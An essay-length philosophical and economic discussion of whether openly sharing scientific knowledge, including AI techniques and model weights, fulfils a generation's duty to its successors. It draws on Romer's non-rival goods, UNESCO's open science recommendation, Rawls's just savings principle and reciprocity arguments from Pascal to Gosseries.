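# Open Scientific Knowledge as a Bequest to Later Generations

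## What one generation can hand to the next, and what it means to release it

People alive today will leave their successors roads and houses, debts, laws, a climate, and a body of knowledge. Many writers hold that discovering and sharing knowledge is one of the main ways a generation saves for its successors. The philosopher John Rawls, for example, counted knowledge as part of the capital that each generation should pass on. "Successors" here means everyone who comes after the present generation, including today's children and people not yet born. A "bequest" is whatever one generation leaves to the next, intentionally or not.

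Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates this view. A method for building or improving AI systems is scientific knowledge, and seems to belong in the bequest along with calculus and the germ theory of disease. A trained model, though, is also a working tool. It consists of a very long list of numbers, its "weights", and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives arguments for and against models whose weights anyone can download. Such models spread power more widely and let outside researchers study safety, and keeping some models closed might significantly hinder open science. But users can easily disable external safeguards such as content filters and retrain the model as they like, and the developer cannot recall the file once others have copied it.

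### Sharing without dividing

If ten people equally share a machine that runs for 40 hours a week, each gets four hours, and if ten more people join, each gets two. If ten people share a mathematical proof, each has the whole proof, and so does everyone who joins later. Economists call the machine a rival good and the proof a non-rival good, because one person can use the proof without leaving less of it for others.

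Non-rivalry matters so much for inheritance because the users of the proof need not be alive at the same time. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) contrasts a design with the ability to add, which is tied to a particular human body. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die. A scientific law, a blueprint or a piece of software remains available after the death of the person who produced it.

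Romer also showed how this affects production. Output is F(A, X), where A is the stock of designs and other ideas, and X is everything that must be divided among uses, such as factories, workers and materials. Doubling X doubles output, because the second factory can use the same designs as the first: F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). Doubling A as well must therefore more than double output. In Romer's example, engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, and one factory makes 100,000 of them a year. A second factory doubles the storage produced. If the engineers had spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would have produced three times the original amount. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, concluded that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head. A bequest of ideas, unlike one of machines, therefore isn't spread thinner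 when there are more successors.

A non-rival good may still not be shared, because it can be "excludable", meaning that its owner can stop others from using it. In *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, also from 1990, Romer used cases from the newspapers. In one, two former employees of the chemical company Du Pont had threatened to reveal how it made Lycra, and asked for $10 million. Disclosure would have let others make Lycra without stopping Du Pont from making it. Owners can exclude people through law (patents, copyright), technology (encryption, copy protection) or secrecy, and an AI developer can use all three with a file of weights.

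### Producing, preserving and disclosing

Talk of "leaving knowledge" to successors conflates producing knowledge, preserving it, and disclosing it, which differ greatly in what they require. The Lycra process was produced and preserved but not disclosed. Roman concrete, which Jones mentions as an idea that people forgot and might have to reinvent, shows that preservation can fail even when a technique has been widely used.

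Producing knowledge is saving in the ordinary sense, since it uses labour and equipment that could have served present consumption. Romer reports that General Electric put its investment in turbine blade design at more than $200 million. UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science (2021) gives countries a guide figure of at least 1% of national income for research and development.

Preservation costs less in any one year, but the expense continues because archives need servers, staff and readable formats for as long as anyone wants the contents. Dominik, Nzweundji and colleagues (2022), in *Open Science*, regard the record of science as part of humankind's shared cultural heritage and want the whole past record to be free to all. They point out that this takes sustainable infrastructure for archiving as well as changes to copyright. Chan (2025), in *Reimagining Inclusive Open Science for Equity,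 Justice, and Sustainability*, a discussion paper for research funders, lists editing, translation, curation and stewardship as often unseen labour that makes knowledge meaningful across generations.

A generation gives up comparatively little by publishing what it already knows. Copying a file costs almost nothing, though making it intelligible costs more because, as Dominik and colleagues note, two-thirds of the world's population does not understand English. The larger loss is the owner's advantage over competitors, but much of that loss is a transfer within the present generation. Du Pont's rivals and customers, for example, would largely have gained what it would have lost in profit. Most of the sacrifice that makes knowledge a form of saving therefore lies in research and upkeep. However, firms invest in new designs because they can keep some of the benefit, a point central to Romer's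 account of growth. If a rule of universal disclosure took that benefit away, later generations would get free access to a smaller stock of knowledge, unless governments or charities paid for the missing research.

### What lasts and what goes out of date

*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy by impersonal means. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can.

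Explicit ideas last longest. The Pythagorean theorem is as valid now as when people first proved it, and later generations can usually use a correct result in mathematics or physics if they have a readable copy and the training to follow it.

Data vary more in how long they stay valuable. *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (2021) models an economy where firms can reuse data in later periods, but old data lose value at a fixed rate. At an illustrative rate of 20% a year, a dataset would keep about a tenth of its value after ten years. This seems right for records of what shoppers clicked on, but it is wrong for a century-old series of temperature readings, which nobody can go back and collect. In the same model, firms also turn data into new kinds of goods that feed later research, so what people learned from the data can outlast the data.

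An algorithm may be useful for decades, while the program that implements it may stop running within a few years because the software around it has changed. UNESCO therefore asks researchers to accompany code with open data and a specification of the environment needed to compile and run it.

Model weights have so far aged fast. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3 as the best downloadable language models at the start of 2025, and newer models have since overtaken both. The techniques behind these models age much more slowly. The attention mechanism, a method from the 2010s that lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input, is still in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A published technique is therefore probably the more durable bequest, and an old set of weights may matter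 to later generations mostly through what people did with it while it was new.

Tacit skill is lost unless people keep teaching it, and explicit knowledge depends on it. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr's point that no set of instructions can ever be complete, since writing everything down would cost too much and carrying out a technique always takes judgement. In Ide's model of how such skill passes down, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts, and a novice acquires exactly the skill of the expert she works for. With equal numbers of novices and experts, if each producing expert needs four novices, only the most skilled quarter of experts teach. If machines take over enough entry-level tasks to cut the number to three, the most skilled third teach, and the average teacher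 is worse. Output rises at once, but growth afterwards can slow, even though no novice has lost a job. The effect can reverse if automation lets the best experts run larger operations, and Ide acknowledges that direct evidence of novices moving between experts in this way is scarce.

But AI may also help preserve tacit knowledge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents evidence that language models can infer this knowledge from experts' decisions, put it into words and help novices learn it. To the extent that this works, archives will be able to hold some of the knowledge that used to be lost when experts died.

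### Open science and its permitted restrictions

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on Open Science in November 2021. It is not binding, but it is the nearest thing to an agreed international definition. Under the Recommendation, open science covers practices that make scientific knowledge in many languages "openly available, accessible and reusable for everyone", increase collaboration, and let people outside the scientific community help create and judge knowledge. This knowledge includes publications, research data, teaching materials, software, source code and hardware designs. Users should get it free of charge, immediately or as quickly as possible, either in the public domain or under a licence that allows them to reuse, adapt and distribute it. Charging readers for immediate access to a paper does not meet the standard. UNESCO also says that open science, as a global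 public good, "should belong to humanity in common".

The text also has a closed list of exceptions. Restrictions on access must be proportionate, and governments and institutions can justify them only by appeal to:

- human rights, privacy and respect for the human subjects of research
- national security, legal process and public order
- confidentiality, personal information and intellectual property
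- sacred and secret indigenous knowledge
- rare, threatened or endangered species

When data or code cannot be fully open, holders may still share them with particular users under defined criteria. Chan gives the common summary of this approach, "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Chan also argues that some knowledge, especially that of indigenous communities, should not circulate openly at all.

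UNESCO's list of grounds for restricting access does not separately include harm to later generations, so anyone who wanted to withhold a dangerous AI technique for their sake would have to argue from national security, public order or human rights. The list does include intellectual property, so a company can keep its model weights private for purely commercial reasons and still comply with the Recommendation. UNESCO also expects restrictions to change over time, making data more or less accessible. A developer who releases weights, however, cannot later restrict access to the copies people have already downloaded.

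### From a published paper to downloadable weights

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the common framing of AI release as either open or closed a false dichotomy. It instead uses the six-level scale from Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

| Level | What people outside the developer get |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, beyond what the developer chooses to describe |
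| Gradual or staged | Access that widens in steps |
| Hosted | Use of the model through a website or app that the developer runs |
| Cloud-based or API | A connection through which their own programs can send requests to the model |
| Downloadable | Usually the weights and the model's architecture, while other parts may stay private |
| Fully open | Weights, source code, training data and documentation |

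This scale ranks finished systems, so a paper that explains a technique does not fit on it. A laboratory can publish its method and keep every model it builds, or release the weights and say little about how it trained them. A reader with enough data, hardware and tacit skill can rebuild the result from the paper alone. Published code shortens that work, although Solaiman and colleagues note that code is largely unrunnable if it depends on libraries that only one organisation has.

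A developer that offers a model through a hosted service or API keeps the weights, so it can watch for misuse and cut users off. Some capability still gets out through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher", because a hosted service supplies those outputs. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and can no longer control what users do with their copies.

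Not everyone can use released model weights. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B required at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers, and that DeepSeek v3 required about $256,000 worth. But small distilled versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model could run on a personal computer. If hardware gets cheaper and compression improves, many more people may eventually be able to use a model that only well-funded groups can run in the year of its release. Later generations would then feel more of its effects, good and bad, than the people who decided to publish it.

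### The question in its precise form

We can ask of each release whether it gives later generations more worthwhile choices than it takes away, compared with what they would have had without it. The broader question of whether openness is good for them is too vague to answer because releases can differ so much.

The question is about choices because a release can add to what successors know and still remove an option they would otherwise have had, such as keeping a capability out of general circulation until defences exist. "Foreclosure" here means removing a choice in this way. The word "worthwhile" is needed because the number of choices is not enough to judge by. A recipe for a new pathogen gives somebody an extra choice, but hardly anyone would consider it a gain.

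Judging a release is difficult mostly because it has to be compared with what would happen without it. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones, so for many capabilities an adequate substitute (another route to much the same capability) will arrive soon whatever a given developer does. In that case, releasing the model gives successors the benefits only a few months earlier, and withholding it would protect them for only as long. Where no substitute is on the way, a release can greatly benefit successors and also greatly limit their choices.

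## Rawls: knowledge as part of what each generation must save

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) proposed a "just savings principle", a rule for how much capital, including knowledge, justice requires each generation to save for later ones. He argued for it in only a few pages, mostly in section 44, and warned that the question of how much one generation owes later ones puts any ethical theory to "severe if not impossible tests".

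### Between saving nothing and saving two-thirds

Rawls derived his principles from an imaginary agreement. People in the "original position" choose the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their own class, abilities or beliefs, so they cannot tailor the rules to suit themselves. Rawls argued that they would put equal basic liberties first and would also adopt the "difference principle", under which inequalities of wealth are just only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

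The difference principle fails between generations because people can help later generations but not earlier ones. Among contemporaries, the rich can pay taxes that support the poor. But if saving makes each generation richer than the last, the worst-off people are the poor of the earliest generation, who do best if they consume everything they produce. Rawls concluded that the principle, applied to saving, would lead to no saving at all, or to too little for later people to exercise their liberties effectively.

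Utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most total well-being, has the opposite problem, because it can demand too much saving. The economist Frank Ramsey calculated in 1928 how much it would demand, and Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, applied Ramsey's result to more recent estimates. Mogensen, in *The good news about just saving*, uses Arrow's figure to show what Rawls was trying to avoid. Suppose that each unit of capital yields α units of output a year, and let θ measure how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If everyone's well-being counts equally whenever they live, total well-being is highest when consumption grows at a rate of α/θ. Capital must then grow at the same rate, so a society with capital K saves (α/θ)K out of an income of αK. The share it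 saves is 1/θ, however productive its capital is. Arrow cites estimates of 1.5 or less for θ, so the society would have to save at least two-thirds of its income. He called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

Rawls did not think that anyone could calculate the exact rate that justice requires. He hoped to rule out both extremes.

### Choosing a rule without knowing when one lives

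The people in the original position do not know which generation they belong to, or whether their society is rich or poor, agricultural or industrial. They do know that they are all alive at the same time, which gives them a reason not to save. Their decision cannot change whether earlier generations saved, and whatever those generations did, they will have more to consume if they save nothing. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by not cooperating even though all would gain if everyone cooperated.

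Rawls did not let every generation take part in choosing the savings rule, because he thought an assembly of everyone who will ever live would "stretch fantasy too far". Brandstedt gives the more specific reason that a savings rule affects who will ever exist, so the delegates would have to vote on rules under which some of them would never have lived.

Rawls instead added two conditions. The parties care about their immediate descendants, as heads of families might, and they must choose a rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Critics objected that the first condition assumed the concern for the future that the theory was supposed to justify. In later work Rawls dropped it and relied on the second, which prevents any generation from exempting itself. Because the same rule applies to everybody, someone who wants their grandparents to have saved a tenth of their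 income must also save a tenth in the same circumstances. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains, Rawls was describing an ideal case in which everyone follows the chosen rule. He left the case of predecessors who broke it, such as grandparents who saved nothing, to a separate theory of non-compliance.

Mogensen finds the revised condition hard to interpret. If the parties pick the rule they would most like their ancestors to have followed, they may pick a very demanding one, since they don't bear their ancestors' sacrifices. Mogensen's solution uses evidential decision theory, under which people should choose the option they would be happiest to learn they had chosen, even if the choice does not cause the good outcome. In the ideal case, all generations follow the same rule, so parties who choose to save nothing learn that their ancestors saved nothing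 either. If they choose a high rate, they learn that they inherited more, but they must also give up more themselves. This gives them a reason to save something. Mogensen leaves open how much, which depends on how they weigh a larger inheritance against their own sacrifice.

### A schedule that rises and then stops

The parties choose a rate of saving for each level of development. They weigh what they would willingly set aside for their children and grandchildren against what they would feel entitled to claim from their parents and grandparents, until they find a rate that seems fair from both sides. Poor societies save at a low rate because saving is harder for them. Rawls also thought the parties would not impose a very high rate on early generations in the hope that they themselves will live later, because they must be able to keep to the rule in good faith if their own society turns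 out to be poor.

Rawls's just savings principle aims at a society that has enough material resources to sustain just institutions and where everyone can exercise the basic liberties. Once a society has securely achieved this, justice no longer requires net saving. Commentators therefore divide the principle into an accumulation stage and a steady-state stage, in which people must maintain their institutions and the resources behind them but owe their successors no further growth. Rawls did not think that reaching this point took great wealth, which he suspected might become "a positive hindrance".

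In a hypothetical example of the schedule, part of the saving is research. Without any saving, every generation would produce 100 units of output, meaning what remains after upkeep. Each unit saved raises the output of every later generation by three units.

| Generation | Output | Savings rate | Amount saved | Of which research | Left to consume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10% | 10 | 2 | 90 |
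| Second | 130 | 20% | 26 | 6 | 104 |
| Third | 208 | 25% | 52 | 16 | 156 |

The first generation consumes 90 when it could have consumed 100. The second and third consume more than 100 even though they save at higher rates. A fourth generation would start with an output of 364. If just institutions need an output of 350, the fourth generation could stop adding to the stock and consume all 364, as long as it maintained what it had inherited.

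Rawls's rule constrains the total amount saved but not its division between research and machines. However, research contributes to the total only if somebody preserves the results. If the second generation's findings disappeared, the third generation's output would be 190 instead of 208.

### Working for people who come later

Losses like the first generation's 10 units troubled the Russian writer Alexander Herzen and the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Herzen saw a chronological unfairness in human development, because later people profit from their predecessors' labour without making the same sacrifice. Kant found it disconcerting that so many generations should carry burdens for a building that only the last would be lucky enough to live in.

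Rawls called these feelings natural but misplaced. Economic benefits flow only forwards in time. Nobody can change this, so it is neither just nor unjust. Justice concerns how institutions deal with the fact, and they deal with it fairly if they follow a rule that people would accept without knowing which generation they belong to. Rawls also rejected the idea that the last generation gives the whole process its meaning, since every generation has its own aims and none exists to serve another.

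This reply does not compensate the first generation, which Rawls admitted might not gain. But his principle limits its loss. In section 46 he argues that once a generation has done its fair share towards just institutions, nobody can require more of it, even if later people would benefit greatly. Herzen's complaint is also weaker for knowledge than for some other kinds of saving. A generation that develops a vaccine can use the knowledge at once without leaving any less of it for later people.

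Giving later people's well-being less weight simply because it comes later, which economists call "pure time preference", would reduce what the present owes them. Rawls rejected this in section 45. He argued that the future may seem less important to people today, just as today will seem less important to people in the future, and that it would be arbitrary to prefer either view. Parties who do not know when they live would accept neither. In practice, Rawls wrote, living people who discount in this way take advantage of their position in time to favour their own interests. He did allow discounting future benefits for uncertainty and using interest rates to ration investment funds.

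Arrow came to the opposite conclusion. He found it reasonable to treat all generations alike, but thought that doing so conflicted with a very strong intuition against excessive saving. He tentatively settled on a pure time preference of about 1% a year. If capital returns 5% a year, this lowers the required saving rate in his model only from 67% to about 53%, which supports Rawls's opinion that discounting merely softens the consequences of a mistaken principle. Rawls avoids such high saving rates by setting a goal at which compulsory accumulation ends.

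The dispute matters especially for research. Arrow describes an investment that only the first generation can make and that gives every later generation a small benefit. Without time preference, almost any sacrifice for it would be worthwhile, because a finite loss would bring endless gains. A mathematical proof is closer to this investment than a machine is, because a proof does not wear out. A theory that adds up benefits without discounting them could therefore require early generations to put nearly everything into research, unless it also has a limit like Rawls's.

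### Which knowledge counts as capital

Rawls notes in a parenthesis that capital is more than factories and machines. He also counts the learning, culture and practical skills that people need to have just institutions and to give liberty its fair value. He uses "the fair value of liberty" to mean roughly that political rights should be worth as much to a poor citizen as to a rich one.

On a strict reading, the qualification limits the list. Literacy, law, accounting and public health clearly belong on it, but an isolated theorem in number theory or a better way to make perfume may not. This reading fits the rest of section 44, where Rawls says that justice does not require early generations to save only to make later ones wealthier. But he also says that each generation must "preserve the gains of culture and civilization". He lists this duty separately from the duty to set capital aside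 and attaches no condition about institutions to it. So the theorem might deserve preservation even if proving it did not count as saving.

Rawls did not work out what all this means for science. The rest of this subsection is inference from his text.

A generation has a duty to preserve the knowledge it inherits, even in the steady state. If knowledge is part of the capital that supports just institutions, a society that let its medical or legal knowledge decay would leave its successors with less capital, as it would if it let bridges collapse.

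The duty to add to knowledge, on the other hand, ends once just institutions are secure. Some research would still be compulsory, because a society needs it to maintain what it has as circumstances change. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, for example, so a society that stopped looking for new drugs would slowly lose the protection it had. Research that would only make a just society richer or better informed would be optional.

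Knowledge that undermines just institutions may not count as saving. Suppose the third generation in the example spends 10 of its 16 research units on a technique that lets officials find and punish every dissenter. On the strict reading, it has saved 42 units, about 20% of its output, and has fallen short of its 25% rate. Real cases are harder to classify because one technique can both support and undermine just institutions. A better method for training language models might help courts translate testimony and also help secret police read private messages. Rawls gives irreversible damage as an example of the "grave offenses against other generations" that a democratic majority can commit. Releasing an AI technique that seriously harmed just institutions and that nobody could recall would seem to be such an offence.

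### The missing premise about openness

Section 44 does not require knowledge to be open. A company could keep its discoveries secret, pass them only to its next owners, and on Rawls's account it might still have contributed to its generation's saving. Rawls requires each generation to pass on "a fair equivalent in real capital" for what it received. To derive openness from this requirement, one must add the premise that knowledge successors can use only with an owner's consent is not equivalent to knowledge they can use freely. One way to defend this premise is to appeal to indirect reciprocity, in which people repay their predecessors by giving to their successors.

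In *Justice Between Authors*, Nunziato (2002) made a similar argument about successive generations of authors. Copyright law has traditionally limited authors' rights, and these limits let later authors borrow from earlier works. Nunziato objected that digital publishers were escaping the limits through encryption and "clickwrap" licences, which users accept by clicking a button. E-book authors who had drawn on earlier books were forbidding readers to copy any portion of their own, and film companies were encrypting DVDs of films that had borrowed from older films. Nunziato concluded that each generation of authors must accept limits on its rights, including rights it creates through contracts and technology, for the benefit of the next.

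Hughes and Merges (2017), in *Copyright and Distributive Justice*, read Rawls differently. They argue that just savings does not require an end to exclusive rights, because wealth can build up as it passes from one private owner to another. They assume that copyright leads people to produce more works, and because it expires, those works eventually become free for everyone. They also think that copyright helps preserve skills that cannot be archived, such as those of a film crew. For comparison, they cite an American company that obtained the rights to 1,200 German patents on dyes and related chemicals after the First World War. In 1920 it made only five of the intermediate chemicals, because the patents did not give enough detail to reproduce the inventions. Hughes and Merges acknowledge that creative professions have sometimes survived without copyright, as film-making did in the early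 Soviet Union, and that no historical case shows what happens to such skills when a country suddenly abolishes copyright.

The two articles are closer than they look, because Hughes and Merges rely on rights that expire and on works that survive until then, while Nunziato objects mainly to private controls that can last indefinitely. The same distinction applies to AI. A patent on a training method makes the method public and expires after a fixed term, after which successors can use it freely. But a company can keep a method or model weights secret indefinitely, and successors will get them only if somebody chooses to disclose them or hand them on.

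Exclusive rights would also have to help the worst-off. Rawls discusses a similar trade-off in section 46. The economist John Maynard Keynes had argued that the huge accumulation of capital before the First World War was possible only because wealth went to rich people who invested it instead of spending it. Rawls observed that Keynes's argument, whether or not its premises are true, can rest entirely on improvements in the working class's situation. A patent that restricts access now to pay for further research would need the same kind of defence.

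A narrower premise about openness is easier to accept. Citizens cannot use their political rights on roughly equal terms if only some of them can read the laws, the public statistics and the evidence behind government policy. Rawls's phrase about the fair value of liberty therefore supports open access to such knowledge, but it gives little support to publishing the recipe for a synthetic fibre.

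### Whether disclosure is saving

Rawls describes saving as "abstaining from the immediate gains which are available". By this standard, publishing a finished result is hardly saving, since the discloser often gives up little. But the phrase about a fair equivalent in real capital suggests measuring saving by how much successors receive. For machines, the two measures usually rise together, because a generation that wants to leave more of them has to consume less.

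Sharing knowledge can make a later generation richer even if the earlier one saves no more. Suppose that disclosure lets many firms use the second generation's research, and that this raises the return on each unit of research from three to five. The third generation's output rises from 208 to 220, although the second generation has saved the same amount. The gain depends on how researchers respond. If firms could no longer profit from secrecy and halved their research, and people consumed the resources this freed, the third generation's output would be 205, slightly below the 208 it would have been with secrecy.

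It seems more accurate, then, to treat disclosure as a way of getting more out of saving. This makes the duty to disclose harder to escape in one respect. Rawls asks less of poor generations, and limits what anyone can ask of the others, because saving is a burden. Those limits don't excuse a generation from disclosure that requires almost no sacrifice, and Rawls's natural duty "to uphold and to further just institutions" could well require disclosure that helps to secure them. But a laboratory that publishes a dangerous technique might lose little itself while exposing many people to serious harm, and a savings schedule doesn't account for that risk because it measures only what savers give up.

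### Whether the duty to save ends too early

If the duty to add to knowledge ends once just institutions exist, a secure and just society could close its physics departments without wronging its successors. Philosophers disagree about whether it may even keep them open at public expense. The Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle* treats saving in the steady state as supererogatory (good but not required). Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, reports stricter readings. Frédéric Gaspart and Axel Gosseries hold that further saving would be unjust, with some exceptions, and Daniel Attas would permit it only if it benefits the least advantaged. These stricter readings have some logic, since a society could spend the same money on its own poor.

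A society may have reasons to continue other than its successors' claims of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposed duty to respect the valuable goods that earlier people handed down and the long-term projects of people alive now. This duty would be owed to past and present people, though future people would benefit. Science is plausibly such a project, and wilfully destroying it could be wrong even in a society that had met its savings target.

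Picchio goes further and argues that the parties in the original position would not agree to stop saving. They would prefer a "positive savings principle", under which every generation, however wealthy, leaves the next one richer. Picchio compares the options using hypothetical income levels. If nobody saves, every generation gets 2. Under Rawls's two-stage rule, the first generation gets 1, the second 3, and every later one 5. Under positive saving, the first three get 1, 3 and 4, and later generations get more than 5.

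Parties who looked only at the worst outcome under each rule would choose not to save, because the worst outcome is 2 without saving and 1 with it. Picchio thinks this is too cautious, because the parties cannot estimate their odds of being in any particular generation, the first generation's sacrifice is bearable, and later generations gain a great deal. In these conditions, Picchio considers it reasonable to pick the rule with the best possible outcome, an approach known as "maximax", and the parties would then choose positive saving.

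Maximax can also lead to absurd choices. It would favor a rule that kept every generation but the last at 1 and left the last an enormous fortune, because that rule has the highest best outcome. Picchio replies that the parties can imagine being the first generation of a just society but not the last, because Rawls conceives of society as cooperation that continues from one generation to the next. This reply excludes the example, but only by adding another restriction on what the parties may consider. Much of the argument then depends on the restrictions, so someone who doubts them has little reason to accept maximax.

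Picchio's complaint about free riding does not depend on maximax. In Rawls's steady state, people enjoy everything their predecessors built up and only have to maintain it, whereas under positive saving every generation after the first receives something and adds to it. Rawls might answer that people who keep to fair terms are not free riders, an objection Picchio considers, or that upkeep is itself a contribution. The complaint has some force for knowledge, since keeping an archive usually takes much less effort than making the discoveries in it.

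Picchio also cites the economist Benjamin Friedman, who links growth to the spread of liberal values and stagnation to declining civility and trust in democracy. If Friedman is right, a society that stopped growing could lose the institutions Rawls thought it had secured, and Rawls's principle would then require it to keep saving. Picchio admits the link is controversial and does not settle whether endless growth is possible on a finite planet.

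A duty to keep growing would make research more important than it is in Rawls's version. As a society accumulates machines, each extra one adds less to output, so growth through physical capital becomes increasingly burdensome. Picchio notes that technological change is arguably the most important source of growth. So a rich society would probably have to meet the positive savings principle mainly through new discoveries, though Picchio does not draw this conclusion. The principle would not require the society to publish all of them, and it would count against releasing any that seemed likely to leave later generations poorer.

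## Knowledge as an inheritance held in common

Rawls's savings schedule requires people to share what they know only if an extra premise is added. A second tradition makes openness part of the duty to later generations. Its proponents argue that every discoverer uses knowledge that countless earlier people produced, so nobody may keep it from those who come next. The argument developed over three centuries, mostly in works on other subjects.

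### What the living owe to the dead

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal defended experiments on the vacuum in *Preface to the Treatise on Vacuum*, written in 1647 for a book he never finished. Many scholars of his time treated ancient authors as authorities on physics, and the ancients had held that nature does not allow a vacuum. Pascal replied that we can learn what earlier people wrote from old books, but need experiment and reasoning to learn how nature works. He argued that the ancients had reasoned well from the few observations they had, and that later people know more because they start where the ancients stopped. From there, he wrote, "the slightest effort causes us to mount still higher".

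Pascal observed that bees built hexagons as exactly a thousand years earlier as they did in his own day. People, however, keep their predecessors' knowledge in books and add to it, so he compared the succession of human beings to "a single man who subsists forever and learns continually". He argued that if the ancients had not dared to add to what they received, they would have deprived themselves and their posterity of new knowledge. He wrote that later thinkers are indebted to earlier ones, but concluded only that they may contradict the ancients without ingratitude. He took it for granted that the books would be there to read.

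In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a letter of February 1790, Madison argued that nature gave the living only the earth in its natural state, and that anyone who benefits from what earlier people added to it owes something in return, which he called a "charge". He was answering Jefferson, who had argued that the earth belongs to the living, so that no generation can bind the next, and that public debts, laws and constitutions should lapse after 19 years. Madison thought a generation may even borrow mainly for posterity's benefit, as the United States perhaps had. He held that fairness requires only that the dead do not charge the living more than they advanced to them.

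Madison's letter supports openness less than it seems to. He thought the living could discharge their debt to the dead only by carrying out "the will of the dead accompanying the improvements". An inventor who left a secret process to his children, with instructions to keep it secret, could therefore claim Madison's support. To derive a duty of openness, one has to argue that the living should discharge the debt by benefiting successors in general, rather than the people the dead chose.

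Léon Bourgeois, a French politician who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, held in *Solidarité* (1902, first published in 1896) that everyone is born a debtor to human society, because everyone starts life enjoying an immense capital that earlier generations saved. It includes tools, words, ideas and knowledge of the surrounding world. Bourgeois thought this inheritance put the humblest worker of his day as far ahead of a person in the Stone Age as a genius was ahead of the worker.

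Because people are born into this debt without agreeing to it, Bourgeois borrowed the "quasi-contract" from French civil law, an obligation that arises without any agreement. *Social debt and the quasi-contract* (Chassagnon, Chapas and Haned, 2026) gives the example of an heir who accepts an estate and must then settle its debts. The terms of Bourgeois's social quasi-contract are those that people would have accepted if they had been consulted equally and freely beforehand. People meet this obligation by sharing burdens with their contemporaries, through taxes and social insurance, and by passing on the common capital. Bourgeois described that capital as a trust, and as "a living organization in a process of perpetual evolution", so each generation must develop it as well as guard it.

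Bourgeois also had an answer for owners who felt robbed. If someone receives a farm on condition of giving part of each harvest to other people, handing over that part takes away none of the farmer's rights, because the farmer never had a right to it. This reasoning also applies to trade secrets, though he was not writing about them. A laboratory that publishes its findings gives up nothing it was entitled to keep, if it received inherited knowledge on condition that it share the results.

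An owner would dispute that such a condition exists. Chassagnon and colleagues concede that Bourgeois does not rigorously derive a duty of solidarity from the fact that people depend on one another. They also note that he never explained how to measure the debt and instead proposed pooling risks and benefits. Liberal critics saw his doctrine as disguised collectivism, while the socialist Jean Jaurès found it too timid. Measurement is a smaller problem if people meet the debt by sharing knowledge, since a rule such as "publish what you find" requires no calculation. But such a rule places no burden on people who discover nothing and a heavy one on a firm whose only asset is its discovery.

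In a 1942 essay now known as *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton described a community that already lived by such a rule. He listed four norms that scientists hold one another to, including one he called "communism", which many later writers changed to "communalism". Under this norm, scientific findings belong to the community because they come from collaboration between past and present researchers. Discoverers keep only the recognition, for instance by having a law named after them, and they must not keep their findings secret. Merton acknowledged that the norm clashed with treating technology as private property. His essay explains how science works when its members accept the norm, so it leaves open whether a company that never accepted it has any duty to comply.

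### Repaying people who are no longer there

Most of these arguments rely on indirect reciprocity. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* gives the idea in its shortest form: A gives to B, and B gives "back" to C. Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, divides it into a maxim about why the present generation owes something to the next and a maxim about how much it owes. With a premise about openness added, the argument runs as follows:

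1. People alive today received a large body of knowledge from their predecessors, much of it free to use.
2. People who benefit from the efforts of others owe something in return, if they are able to give it.
3. Most of those predecessors are dead, so the return should go to successors.
4. It should be worth at least as much as what the present generation received.
5. Knowledge that people may use only with an owner's permission is worth less to them than knowledge they may use freely.

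The present generation must therefore leave its successors at least as much knowledge as it received, on terms at least as open.

The most obvious objection Gosseries considers is that a gift does not by itself oblige anyone to give something back. He answers that people who take from their predecessors and pass nothing on are free riders, like passengers who travel on the "intergenerational railway" without a ticket. The comparison is imperfect because passengers who don't pay leave others to cover the cost of the train, whereas researchers who died a century ago lose nothing when a laboratory today hides its results. If anyone can complain, it is the laboratory's successors, who are denied the kind of help it relied on.

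If successors have the complaint instead of the dead, the argument also avoids another of Gosseries's objections. A debt to the dead requires that the dead exist in some morally relevant sense, and a liberal state should not base its policies on a belief that many citizens reject. But a debt to successors depends less on repayment and more on the idea that a generation should follow the rule from which it benefited, which is close to Rawls's own requirement.

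Reciprocity also cannot explain why the first generation, which received nothing, should leave anything. This objection is particularly serious for knowledge because, as Gosseries adds, every generation can be seen as the first with respect to the goods it invents or discovers. Suppose a generation inherits 100 public results and discovers 20 more. If it only has to pass on the equivalent of what it received, it can keep the 100 public and never disclose the other 20.

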